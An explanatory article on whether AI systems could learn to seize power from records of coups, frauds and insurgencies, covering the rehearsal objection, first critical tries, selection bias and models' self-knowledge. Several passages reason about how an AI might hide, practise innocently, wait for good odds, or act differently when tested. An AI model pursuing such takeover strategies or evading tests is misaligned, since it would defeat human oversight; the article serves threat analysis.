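# Historical and fictional accounts of power grabs as vicarious experience for AI

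## Why would accounts of past power grabs matter to an AI?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs against the will of the people responsible for those systems. Some researchers think it could happen soon. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had warned of a high risk of a takeover within three years. Others think that even a very intelligent AI would botch the attempt, partly for lack of practice, since nobody has ever seized the whole world.

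An AI would have read a great deal about smaller attempts, though. Developers build language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, from enormous collections of text. These probably include histories of coups and conquests, reports of fraud trials, insurgents' memoirs, business journalism about corporate takeovers, and many stories in which machines rebel. Together, these factual and fictional accounts form the record of power grabs, and the dispute is over how much an AI could learn from it.

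### The rehearsal objection

People who work on AI safety often warn that a model's good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations unlike training. The sceptics argue that its competence may not carry over either. A company that builds an AI to run factories will find and fix its mistakes in running factories, but nobody will do the same for its mistakes in geopolitics. The sceptics don't think reasoning and reading can replace this practice, just as a perfect reasoner in a robot body would fall over at its first backflip however many manuals it had read.

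The rehearsal objection is that an AI would probably fail at takeover because it could not practise the whole task beforehand. On this view, a takeover has many steps that are hard to get right without practice. It depends on large numbers of unpredictable people, and no training set exists for running a secret global conspiracy. The AI would have to gamble at some steps, and a single mistake that somebody noticed could defeat it.

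Sceptics expect a takeover to be more like driving than like Go. Programs went from beating good Go players to beating the best in a matter of months, because a program can play against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected, partly because a car encounters rare events only at the pace of real traffic. Sceptics also expect AI systems to be able to attempt a takeover long before they can succeed, so that early attempts fail and alert people to the danger. Their opponents doubt that the gap is so wide. They point out that educated people learn new fields from books without anyone training them, and think a generally capable AI should be able to do the same.

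A better reply to the sceptics accepts that an AI cannot do some things without practice, but adds that a well-informed AI would know this. It would choose a plan that avoided those things, or find an innocent-looking way to practise them first. Otherwise it would wait, slowly gathering money and influence. Even people with no scruples often hold back until they are likely to get away with something. The sceptics respond that every route through human society includes some untested step, and that waiting is risky if a rival AI may appear in the meantime.

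It therefore matters whether AI systems know what they cannot do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this on programming, where success is easy to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they asked models to estimate, before starting, their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered each model nine work contracts in a row, chosen so that it could fulfil about half. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. By the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to turn down roughly half of them, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly nothing.

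Later models did no better on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review their own underlying model's finished attempts at 100 programming problems and estimate the chance that each was right.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
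| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than asking it whether the work was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but a large gap remained.

Models like these seem unlikely to wait patiently for the right moment to seize power, because an agent that expects to succeed three times in four, but succeeds about once in four, will act too early. Sceptics may not be able to rely on this for long, since none of the models is newer than 2025 and Barkan and colleagues warn that self-assessment could improve rapidly. A model can also make up for poor self-knowledge by being cautious, as Sonnet did. But Sonnet became cautious after its own failures a few contracts earlier, whereas an AI considering a takeover would have only other people's failures to learn from.

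### What a model could learn from other people's attempts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI systems will learn enough from other people's experience to know how to manipulate us. In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), Scott Pelley asked him why people could not just switch off a malevolent system. Hinton answered that such systems will be good at manipulating people because they will have learned from every novel in existence, "all the books by Machiavelli" and political scheming in general.

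Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, quoted Hinton's answer two days after the first broadcast but left out the last sentence, the contentious one, ending instead at "They'll know all that stuff." Few people would deny that a model trained on Machiavelli can report what Machiavelli advised. That is declarative knowledge, which one can state, such as why a particular coup failed. Practical skill is the ability to do something reliably under real conditions, whether or not one can describe it. Hinton moves directly from declarative knowledge to practical skill, and the rehearsal objection amounts to denying that the second follows from the first.

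Hinton has since suggested how it might happen. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes him as saying that AI "learned all those manipulative skills just from trying to predict the next word", since people do a lot of manipulating in the documents on the web. He is referring to pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. The model guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to make the right continuation more likely. This is repeated across a very large collection of text. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that such systems work best when they start with no linguistic knowledge. They acquire a great deal of it during training, without anyone programming it in.

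Hinton told Pelley that predicting words accurately requires understanding. If a novel contains a letter from a courtier who wants a rival dismissed, a model needs some understanding of what the courtier wants, what the king already believes and which lie would work on him to predict the next line well. It therefore seems quite plausible that pretraining teaches something about manipulation beyond the vocabulary. But the king can't respond to the model's guesses, because the text is already written and a bad guess doesn't change the story.

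Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is rehearsal. The model acts, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it towards actions that score well. CBS News described football-playing robots in a Google laboratory whose makers told them to score goals, and the robots worked out how by trial and error. The objection therefore has little force against any ability that developers train in this way. The sceptics accept that an AI trained across a huge range of domains would be a much more serious threat than a specialist. But a model can't practise taking over a real country in this way, so it would have to rely on what it had read for that part of the task.

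In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that people can pick up large, integrated pieces of behaviour by observing what others do and what happens to them, without tedious trial and error of their own. They can learn from examples described in words as well as from live demonstrations. This is known as observational learning, and vicarious experience is what the learner gains from the recorded or observed actions of others without acting. It is most useful where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in coups.

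Bandura also set a limit on vicarious learning. Learners who already have the component skills can easily combine them into a new pattern, but others must first build those skills through further examples and practice. Even then, most people achieve only a rough approximation, which they refine by trying it and seeing what goes wrong. Bandura allowed that people can learn to assemble machinery and behave in unfamiliar social situations from written instructions, so the limit doesn't rule out learning from manuals. Plotters and militants who worked from manuals are the nearest human test. The value of accounts of past power grabs therefore depends on what the reader can already do.

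A language model has much more direct experience with some parts of a power grab than with others. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expects an AI working against a government could recruit human allies, play off people with conflicting goals and spread confusion about who was behind events. Models routinely do some of the tasks involved, such as writing a persuasive message to a particular reader. In remarks that TechRadar reported, Hinton cited studies in which AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better when both could see the target's Facebook page. Those studies cover persuading one person, but not holding a secret coalition together while its members talk to each other and change their minds.

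### Succeeding at the first attempt

Hinton also told Pelley that people normally get it wrong the first time they deal with something totally novel. He meant people dealing with AI, and the rehearsal objection is the same thought applied to an AI dealing with people. Anyone who finds it persuasive in one case should give it some weight in the other.

Safety researchers call the human side of this problem the "first critical try". The idea is that at some point an AI will have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower everyone if it tried, and that people must have got its motives right by then because they won't get to learn from failure. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that humans do sometimes get complex technical things right on the first try, such as the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble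 the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on whether similar, safer cases exist to learn from, rather than on having only one attempt.

Carlsmith was writing about people trying to make AI safe, but the reasoning applies equally to an AI with one chance at power. The record of past power grabs might serve as its lower-stakes setting, though it is weaker preparation than the earlier missions were for the moon landing. The people who ran that programme had flown those missions themselves, with instruments on board, and gravity worked the same way on every flight. Someone who reads about coups learns from other people's attempts, often as the survivors chose to tell them, and faces opponents who may have read the same books. But there have been many more coups than moon landings. An AI could also practise many of the components openly,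 because its ordinary work for users may involve negotiating, persuading and organising. It would then need the record only to learn how others had combined them, which is when vicarious experience helps most on Bandura's account.

The objection also assumes a particular kind of takeover. Carlsmith distinguishes between a single AI that could take over unaided, a group of AIs that would have to coordinate, and many AIs that seek power separately and collectively disempower humanity without a common plan. The sceptics' objection is strongest against a lone AI with a secret global plot. In the uncoordinated case, each AI only has to carry out a smaller power grab, like those in the record, rather than a worldwide conspiracy.

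Carlsmith adds that success is a matter of probability, so there may be a succession of systems with better and better odds rather than a single decisive moment. Early failures would probably serve as warnings, as sceptics hope, but journalists and investigators would also write them up in detail, and later models might well train on the write-ups. These accounts of an AI's attempt to take power would fit another AI's situation better than any account of human coups or frauds.

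### Knowledge, skill and inclination

Knowing what happened in past power grabs, being able to act on that knowledge, and being inclined to do so are different things, though people who argue about what models learn from these accounts often conflate them. In Bandura's theory of human learning, attention and memory determine what a person takes in, component skills and feedback determine whether the person can reproduce it, and incentives determine whether the person does. An exam can test whether a model knows why a coup failed, but testing its skill requires having it act against people or systems that resist.

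Inclination is harder to test. AI researchers distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Bandura's best-known experiment shows how easily one can mistake a lack of propensity for a lack of capability. *Albert Bandura*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the 1965 version. Children watched someone attack a doll, and those who saw the attacker punished copied the attack less than those who saw a reward or no consequence. The difference vanished when the experimenter offered stickers and juice for every action the children could reproduce, which showed that the children who had held back had learned just as much as the others.

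A model that never schemes in a test might be like those children, or it might equally have learned nothing, and its good conduct alone doesn't show which. In lectures that Gibbs reported, Christiano pointed out that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which makes good conduct in a test even weaker evidence of what a model has learned. Testers could also make the opposite mistake, since a model that readily plays the rebel machine may have picked up from fiction how an AI is expected to act but have no idea how to carry out a rebellion.

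Carlsmith draws a similar line between what an AI can choose and how it chooses. Once an AI could take over if it tried, safety depends entirely on how it chooses. Hinton thinks an AI learns to manipulate from its training text, but he traces its motive to the pursuit of goals. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his view that an AI pursuing whatever goal it has been given "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even with no bad actor involved. If he is right about both the skill and the motive, removing Machiavelli from the training text would at best produce an AI that is worse at manipulation but has the same reasons to attempt it.

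## What do the accounts contain, and how accurate are they?

An AI can learn from accounts of power grabs only what people put into them. To learn from another person's decision, a reader needs to know what that person knew at the time, what the options were, which one they chose and what happened as a result. An ideal record would contain all of this for every decision. Written chess games come close, but accounts of power grabs rarely do.

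Most accounts are weakest on what the people involved knew and what else they could have done, which a reader has to know to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose a colonel planning a coup confides in a garrison commander, who tells the president, and the coup fails. Knowing only that the coup failed gives a reader no idea what to do differently. If the account also mentions the commander, the reader may conclude that the colonel made a mistake. But if the colonel had good reasons to trust the commander and every alternative was worse, confiding in the commander was a sensible bet that turned out badly.

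### Coups and insurgencies

Journalists usually establish within days who moved against whom and whether it worked, but they seldom learn what the plotters were thinking. Some plotters describe their thinking in memoirs, but they write these years later and usually want to look brave, clever or patriotic.

Political scientists compile datasets to compare many coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) draws on 14 earlier lists. It defines a coup attempt as any illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and counts an attempt as successful if the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other sources, and found that nearly two thirds did not qualify. They could not verify that 171 of the events had happened. Another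 167 involved no overt attempt, often just a rumoured plot, and 153 were fighting by insurgents. Most of the rejected events did fit the definitions used by whoever first listed them, so the rejections mainly reflect different definitions rather than errors. The final dataset has 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

Researchers can use Powell and Thyne's dataset to study when and where coups happen. For someone learning how to make decisions in a coup, it contains little beyond whether each attempt succeeded, and it measures success crudely, by whether the plotters held power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 count as failures because they removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, while a junta that collapsed on its eighth day would count as a success. Powell and Thyne considered defining success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but decided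 against it because plotters' motives are almost impossible to establish. Coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom. Governments' claims are no more reliable, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.

Later datasets contain more detail. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* introduced Colpus, which separates coups that only replace a leader from more far-reaching ones. The paper criticised the lack of a global dataset recording who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the regime. Coup totals vary a great deal with the definition and the years covered. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events and classes 472 of them as realised, which is more than all of Powell and Thyne's attempts, successful or not.

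Insurgencies last longer than coups and give historians more material. RAND, an American research organisation, studied 71 of them for the US Defense Department. Its *Paths to Victory* (2013) combines a narrative of each war with data on nearly 300 factors. The researchers excluded 12 wars, mostly because they judged that the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the outcome. They scored the government side in each of the other 59 on 15 good practices and 11 bad ones, subtracting the bad from the good. All 28 winning governments had positive scores and all 31 losing ones had negative scores.

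A result this perfect is a little suspicious, because the researchers built the scorecard from wars whose outcomes they already knew. Some of its items are also hard to judge without thinking of the outcome, such as whether the insurgents were better motivated than the government's troops. And sorting old wars correctly is much easier than predicting new ones. But RAND had found in an earlier study of 30 insurgencies that winning governments used many good practices together, and this still held after the researchers added 41 more, so the scorecard isn't merely hindsight.

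The level of detail is a bigger problem for a reader who wants to acquire skill. In the case studies for that earlier project, *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), RAND analysts worked from English-language histories, which were plentiful for Latin America and sparse for much of Africa. They divided each war into two to five phases and deliberately left out the small cycles in which each side adapts to the other, where much of the skill lies. A reader of *Paths to Victory* learns that successful governments were flexible, but learns little about how to respond when an enemy changes tactics. RAND itself says that how to carry out a good practice depends on the context. Ten of the 30 wars had mixed outcomes, so an analyst had to judge which side had done better.

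### Frauds and corporate takeovers

People who investigate frauds can get closer to individual decisions because they often have the company's own papers. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a committee of its board examined its dealings with partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and other employees had set up. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, concluded that some of these deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in just over a year, and found that Fastow had made at least $30 million. They describe the transactions and their consequences in detail.

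The committee's report is much less informative about what the people involved knew and intended. The committee had about three months and no power to compel evidence from outsiders. Fastow and two other former employees declined to answer most or all of its questions, and it saw none of the partnerships' own files. It warned that information from these sources could change its conclusions. Enron had to correct its accounts back to 1997, and the committee attributed the original errors to apparent mistakes, either in how people had structured the deals or in basic accounting. The committee often couldn't tell which parts of the fraud were deliberate, which anyone hoping to learn from it would want to know.

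Fraudsters, too, have reasons to shape their stories, even when they confess. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a supposed investor pays old clients with new clients' money. When he pleaded guilty, he told the court that, as far as he could recall, the fraud began in the early 1990s, when a falling market made it impossible to meet his clients' expectations, according to Financial Advisor's *Bernard Madoff, Mastermind of Giant Ponzi Scheme, Dies at 82*. Newsday's *Ex-Madoff trader says fraud began earlier* reported that one of his former traders, David Kugel, later said the faking of trades began in the early 1970s. Prosecutors then moved the start of the alleged conspiracy from 1992 to the early 1970s, according to IOL's *Madoff fraud stretched to the 1970s*.

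Readers would draw different lessons from the two versions. According to Madoff, his business was legitimate until the market fell and he turned to fraud. If Kugel and the prosecutors are right, the fraud began about twenty years earlier, so the falling market can't explain why it started.

Corporate takeovers probably have the best records, because most are legal and the law requires disclosure. When an American public company asks its shareholders to approve a merger, it sends them a document that normally includes a dated history of the negotiations. Company lawyers write it carefully because shareholders may sue, and a court may then examine the decision in great detail. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had known enough when they agreed to sell it. The court found that the board had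 met for about two hours, listened to a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive and approved the sale without reading the agreement.

That comes close to the ideal for one decision by one board, since a reader can see what the directors knew, what they failed to ask and what they chose. But the judges examined these things because the case depended on them, and they had much less reason to examine how the buyer had planned his approach.

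| Kind of account | What the actor knew, and the options | The choice | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup dataset (Powell and Thyne) | Almost nothing | That someone made an attempt | Success or failure, by a seven-day rule |
| Insurgency case studies (RAND) | Some, in the narratives | Broad practices in each phase | Win or loss, sometimes by an analyst's judgement |
| Fraud inquiry (Powers and colleagues) | Patchy, because key people declined to talk | Detailed, from company papers | Detailed |
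| Takeover ruling (*Smith v. Van Gorkom*) | Detailed where the legal question required it | Detailed | Detailed |

Lawful, supervised acts have the best records. The records get worse the more the people involved had to hide, so an AI that wants to learn about secret seizures of power has poor material to learn from.

### What hindsight does to a story

Most people who write about a power grab already know how it ended, and this changes what they think was likely. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this effect. In the first, people read a description of roughly 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. The other four groups were each told that a different outcome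 had really happened, so three of them were given a false outcome.

The average estimates for the Gurka war, in groups of 20 people, were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimate by people told no outcome | Estimate by people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

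The last column adds up to about 171%, although only one of the outcomes could have happened. Each group had read the same facts and found in them a reason to expect the outcome it had been given. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Being told an outcome raised its estimated likelihood every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

People's beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The description mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who thought the British had won rated this as much more important than did readers who thought the Gurkhas had won. So a reader of history can misjudge the causes of an event even when every stated fact is true.

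Some of this could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged. If an army wins, that is some evidence that it was stronger than it looked. In the second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. In the third, 94 students tried to guess how other students, who had not been told the outcome, would have answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by 8.7 points. A historian trying to work out how a plot looked to the plotters is in roughly the same position.

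FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful study, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The effect is probably real, given the size of the successful study, but it is less dependable than 24 results out of 24 would suggest.

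One of Fischhoff's explanations is that people who know the outcome reason backwards from it, which hides the ways events could have gone differently. Writers who do this can make a confused week of rumours, missed calls and changes of mind look like a plan. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by playing up the forces that won and playing down those that lost.

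A language model doesn't escape this problem, even though in pretraining it has to predict each part of a story before it sees the next, because the author knew the ending when choosing what to include. If histories mention a general's doubts mainly when the general later defected, a model will learn that doubts predict defection more reliably than they do. The problem isn't always severe. The historian who wrote the passage on the Gurka war knew that the British had won, yet people who read it without the ending gave the British only a one in three chance of winning.

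Official inquiries have the same difficulty. beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) quotes the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who found that the agency had received "more than ample information" about Madoff in detailed complaints. He wrote after Madoff had confessed, when those complaints were easy to pick out from everything else the agency had received, though they may well have been alarming at the time. A would-be fraudster who took the finding at face value might conclude that regulators ignore obvious warnings, and become overconfident.

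### Messages and minutes from the time

Court and company files contain many emails, minutes, contracts and invoices that were written before the outcome was known, so hindsight can't affect them. For example, the Enron board's committee learned from company records that the auditor Arthur Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals, and didn't need anyone to remember or admit it.

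Some of this material has gone into training text. American energy regulators published hundreds of thousands of emails by Enron employees after the company failed, and the Pile, an open collection of training text released in 2020, includes them. The emails show people at a failing company arguing, reassuring each other and making plans without knowing what was coming. They are better than a history of the company for teaching a model how decisions look to the people making them.

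Documents from the time have their own limits. People who are doing something illegal often avoid writing it down, so the most important conversations may be missing. The documents can also contain lies. Madoff's clients received statements listing trades that his employees had made up, and a reader who trusted these over later accounts would think he was a very good investor. A collection of emails rarely shows which message changed someone's mind. A model may need the investigators' later account to make sense of the emails, which also exposes it to their hindsight.

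### How accurately do models remember history?

Even an accurate account is of little use if a model recalls it incorrectly. HiST-LLM, an early test of this from 2024, drew on the Seshat Global History Databank, a collection of coded facts about past societies. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI in the sciences, reports that the test has 36,000 data points covering more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Seven models from OpenAI and the Llama and Gemini families answered multiple-choice questions. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), another review, they got between 33.6% and 46% right, which was better than guessing but well below expert level.

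Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than two years old, and many of the questions concerned societies that few people write about. The scores are also little evidence of how well reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, would do. In June 2026 *Reasoning4Sciences* still found no systematic comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones on historical tasks.

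Some newer tests cover better-known history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) introduces a test, built with the help of an experienced examiner, that is based on the history paper of the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. A model could do well on an exam like this and still misdate a few events. That would be a small error for a pupil, but it would matter more to someone learning from a coup, because what a plotter could have known depends on what had already happened. A model that gets the order wrong may credit the plotter with information that arrived a week later.

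Knowing the facts is also different from weighing them. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests mostly measure breadth of knowledge or understanding of words and neglect skills such as reasoning from evidence. They wrote 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, with 10,891 detailed marking criteria. A model needs to reason from evidence to decide whether to believe Madoff or Kugel.

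An AI also needs to see a situation as people at the time saw it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Models were better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, and reasoning models could usually recognise that their own written answers were weak. No model represented the period fully persuasively, though the researchers saw clear progress. This weakness may be temporary, because a model that can spot its own anachronisms might learn to correct them.

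One way to remove hindsight from a model is to train it only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models trained on text written before 1913, which should therefore contain no information about the First World War. But even the largest model recalled only a modest fraction of the events before its cutoff, partly because there is much less old text than modern web text. Underwood and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the right answers, but commercial models were much better at writing answers themselves.

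An AI with web access could check the dates of a coup and compare conflicting accounts before drawing lessons from it, instead of relying on memory. Errors of recall are therefore probably a smaller obstacle than gaps in the accounts themselves. For example, if a colonel never told anyone why a garrison commander seemed trustworthy, a search won't find the reason.

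## How do missing cases distort the lessons?

Some plotters never tell outsiders what they were planning, and if they give up, there may be no account of the plot at all. Missing cases distort the lessons mainly when they differ systematically from the recorded ones, as they usually do, because the recorded cases are then not a fair sample. The resulting error is called selection bias, and it can mislead a reader even if every surviving account is accurate.

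### Why risky methods look better than they are

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, described the problem for managers who try to learn from other companies. These managers can observe only the companies that still exist, and the business press prefers to cover the successful ones. Companies that take big risks tend to do either very well or very badly, and many of those that do very badly go out of business. So risk-taking seems to improve performance among the survivors, even if it makes no difference across all the companies that tried it.

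Suppose a risky practice is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, a safe practice always gains 2, and no account of a loss survives.

| Practice | Possible results | True average | Average in the surviving accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +10 or −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Safe | +2 | 2 | 2 |

A reader would choose the risky practice, although it is the worse of the two. This can happen even if many accounts of its losses survive. If a fraction f of them do, the recorded average for the risky practice is 10(1 − f)/(1 + f). That is higher than the other practice's average of 2 whenever f is below two thirds, so the risky practice looks better if more than a third of its losses are missing.

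Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would also take those qualities, since someone who gives up early or persuades nobody can't lose much money. The same probably goes for coup leaders. The successful ones may well have been bold and persuasive, but so may the ones who failed, since a timid plotter with no followers rarely gets far enough to attempt a coup.

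Denrell and Kovács later showed that the same kind of error arises in real data. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (2015), they used simulations and the New York Times archive to study why some practices become popular, and found that researchers who look only at practices that were once popular get biased estimates of what drives popularity.

### How missing failures inflate success rates

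Missing failures also make success look more common than it is. Let p be the true success rate, s the chance that a success enters the record and f the chance that a failure does. Then:

recorded success rate = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The numerator is the share of all attempts that both succeed and enter the record, and the denominator is the share that enter the record at all. If p = 0.3, s = 1 and f = 0.4, then out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed and all 30 enter the record, but only 28 of the 70 failures do. A reader therefore sees 30 successes in 58 cases and concludes that about 52% of attempts succeed, when the true rate is 30%. For a given p, the recorded rate depends only on the ratio of s to f. If successes and failures were equally likely to go missing, the recorded rate would be right on average, however many were lost.

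In *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias in the Transmission of Cultural Traits*, Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2020) use an equivalent formula to work out what happens when people act on such a record. In their model, companies decide one after another whether to take on the same kind of project. The project is either good, succeeding with probability p above one half, or bad, succeeding with probability 1 − p. No company knows which it is, so each looks at the earlier results it can see.

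If companies could see every result, they would always give up on a bad project eventually. But if they see successes more often than failures and don't allow for this, they may go on adopting it forever. Suppose good projects succeed with probability p and bad ones with probability 1 − p. Companies can then get stuck on a bad project once a success is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to be visible as a failure. If good projects succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, this threshold is only 1.5. Above it, a bad project appears to succeed more than half the time, so each new result tends to make the next company more confident. If plotters imitate one another, they could make the same mistake.

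### Plots that never became coups

Coup datasets suggest that plotters have roughly an even chance of success. In Powell and Thyne's data, 49.7% of attempts succeeded. But the data leave out plots that never became attempts, which large news organisations often find too mundane to report. The Cline Center includes the plots it can find, and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, meaning plots discovered and stopped at the planning stage. The success rate is 54% among attempts and 41% with the conspiracies included.

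Even 41% is probably too high, because the events that researchers add to these lists are mostly failures and plots. An earlier version of the Cline Center list, which ran to the end of 2023, had 1,000 events. The current one has 29 more successes, 56 more failed attempts and 76 more conspiracies. According to the Cline Center's version notes, 113 of these 161 additions were older events found by re-examining the Colpus dataset and the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

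Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, searched much harder in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia for the period from 1949 to 1968. They suspected that existing datasets relied too heavily on Western newspapers, so they compiled a new list without looking at the old ones. They used newspapers from the region, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American documents. The table compares their list with the Cline Center's list at the time.

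| List | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Plots and rumours | Successes as a share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center's | 11 | 6 | 6 | 48% |
| New list | 13 | 9 | 40 | 21% |

Earlier datasets contained all the successful coups and nearly all the failed attempts, but very few of the plots. The two datasets that include plots had no events for Saudi Arabia, where the researchers found eleven. In one, army officers planned in 1955 to kill several members of the royal family and declare a republic. The authorities tried and executed the officers, but the researchers found no mention of the plot in the Western news sources that coup datasets usually rely on.

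The success rate for attempts therefore seems fairly sound. But it isn't the chance of success for someone who is only starting to plot, which was nearer one in five on the new list. That list covers only three undemocratic countries, so it can't give a worldwide figure, and governments may have invented some of the 40 plots. Many observers suspected this of the plot that Saddam Hussein used in 1979 to purge his rivals in Iraq. On the other hand, the list can't include plots that people dropped without telling anyone.

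Powell and Thyne had checked their data for reporting bias by looking at where the coups they couldn't verify took place. If Western newspapers neglected some regions, unverified coups might be concentrated there, but Powell and Thyne found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, point out that the earlier lists of coups probably drew on similar newspapers and so had similar gaps, which comparing the lists would not reveal.

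Plotters also choose whether to go ahead, presumably when they think their chances are good. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* therefore treats attempts as a self-selected group in its statistical model. Even if a complete list of attempts showed that half succeeded, plotters who held back wouldn't necessarily have had the same chance.

Abandoned plots could be especially instructive for someone wondering whether to wait. After King Abdullah of Jordan was assassinated in 1951, Colonel Ali Abu Nuwar and fellow officers planned a coup to put Prince Talal on the throne. Talal became king without it. Ben Hammou and colleagues found this plot in Abu Nuwar's memoirs, but not in any of the datasets they examined. A reader who reads only about attempted coups will miss cases like this one, in which plotters got the king they wanted without acting.

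### Small rebellions and undetected frauds

Data on insurgencies have much the same bias as data on coups. Governments lost 31 of the 59 wars that RAND scored, so rebellion also appears to succeed about half the time. But rebel groups often start small and in secret, and many collapse before outsiders take much notice. The political scientist Janet Lewis collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that only 32% of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset, which many studies of civil war rely on. That dataset only includes conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, so it leaves out groups that fall apart after a few raids.

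With fraud, the bias runs the other way. The most successful frauds are never discovered, so nearly all the frauds people write about failed in the end. In the formula, s is close to zero, so the recorded success rate is too, almost regardless of the true rate.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much fraud goes undetected. They studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check them thoroughly. Journalists were also looking among them for the next big scandal, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so fear of the extra scrutiny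 can't have prevented them.

If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all of it, then the share of fraud that normally comes to light is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. This share ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the kind of misconduct. The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They treat this as an upper bound because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so two thirds or more would normally go undetected. They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit fraud in an average year.

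The weakest point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other auditors' clients. If they had committed it one and a half times as often, the true detection rate would be about 50%, but earlier studies found no such difference, so an error that large seems unlikely. The word "fraud" is also a little strong, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. The cases ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had intended to deceive.

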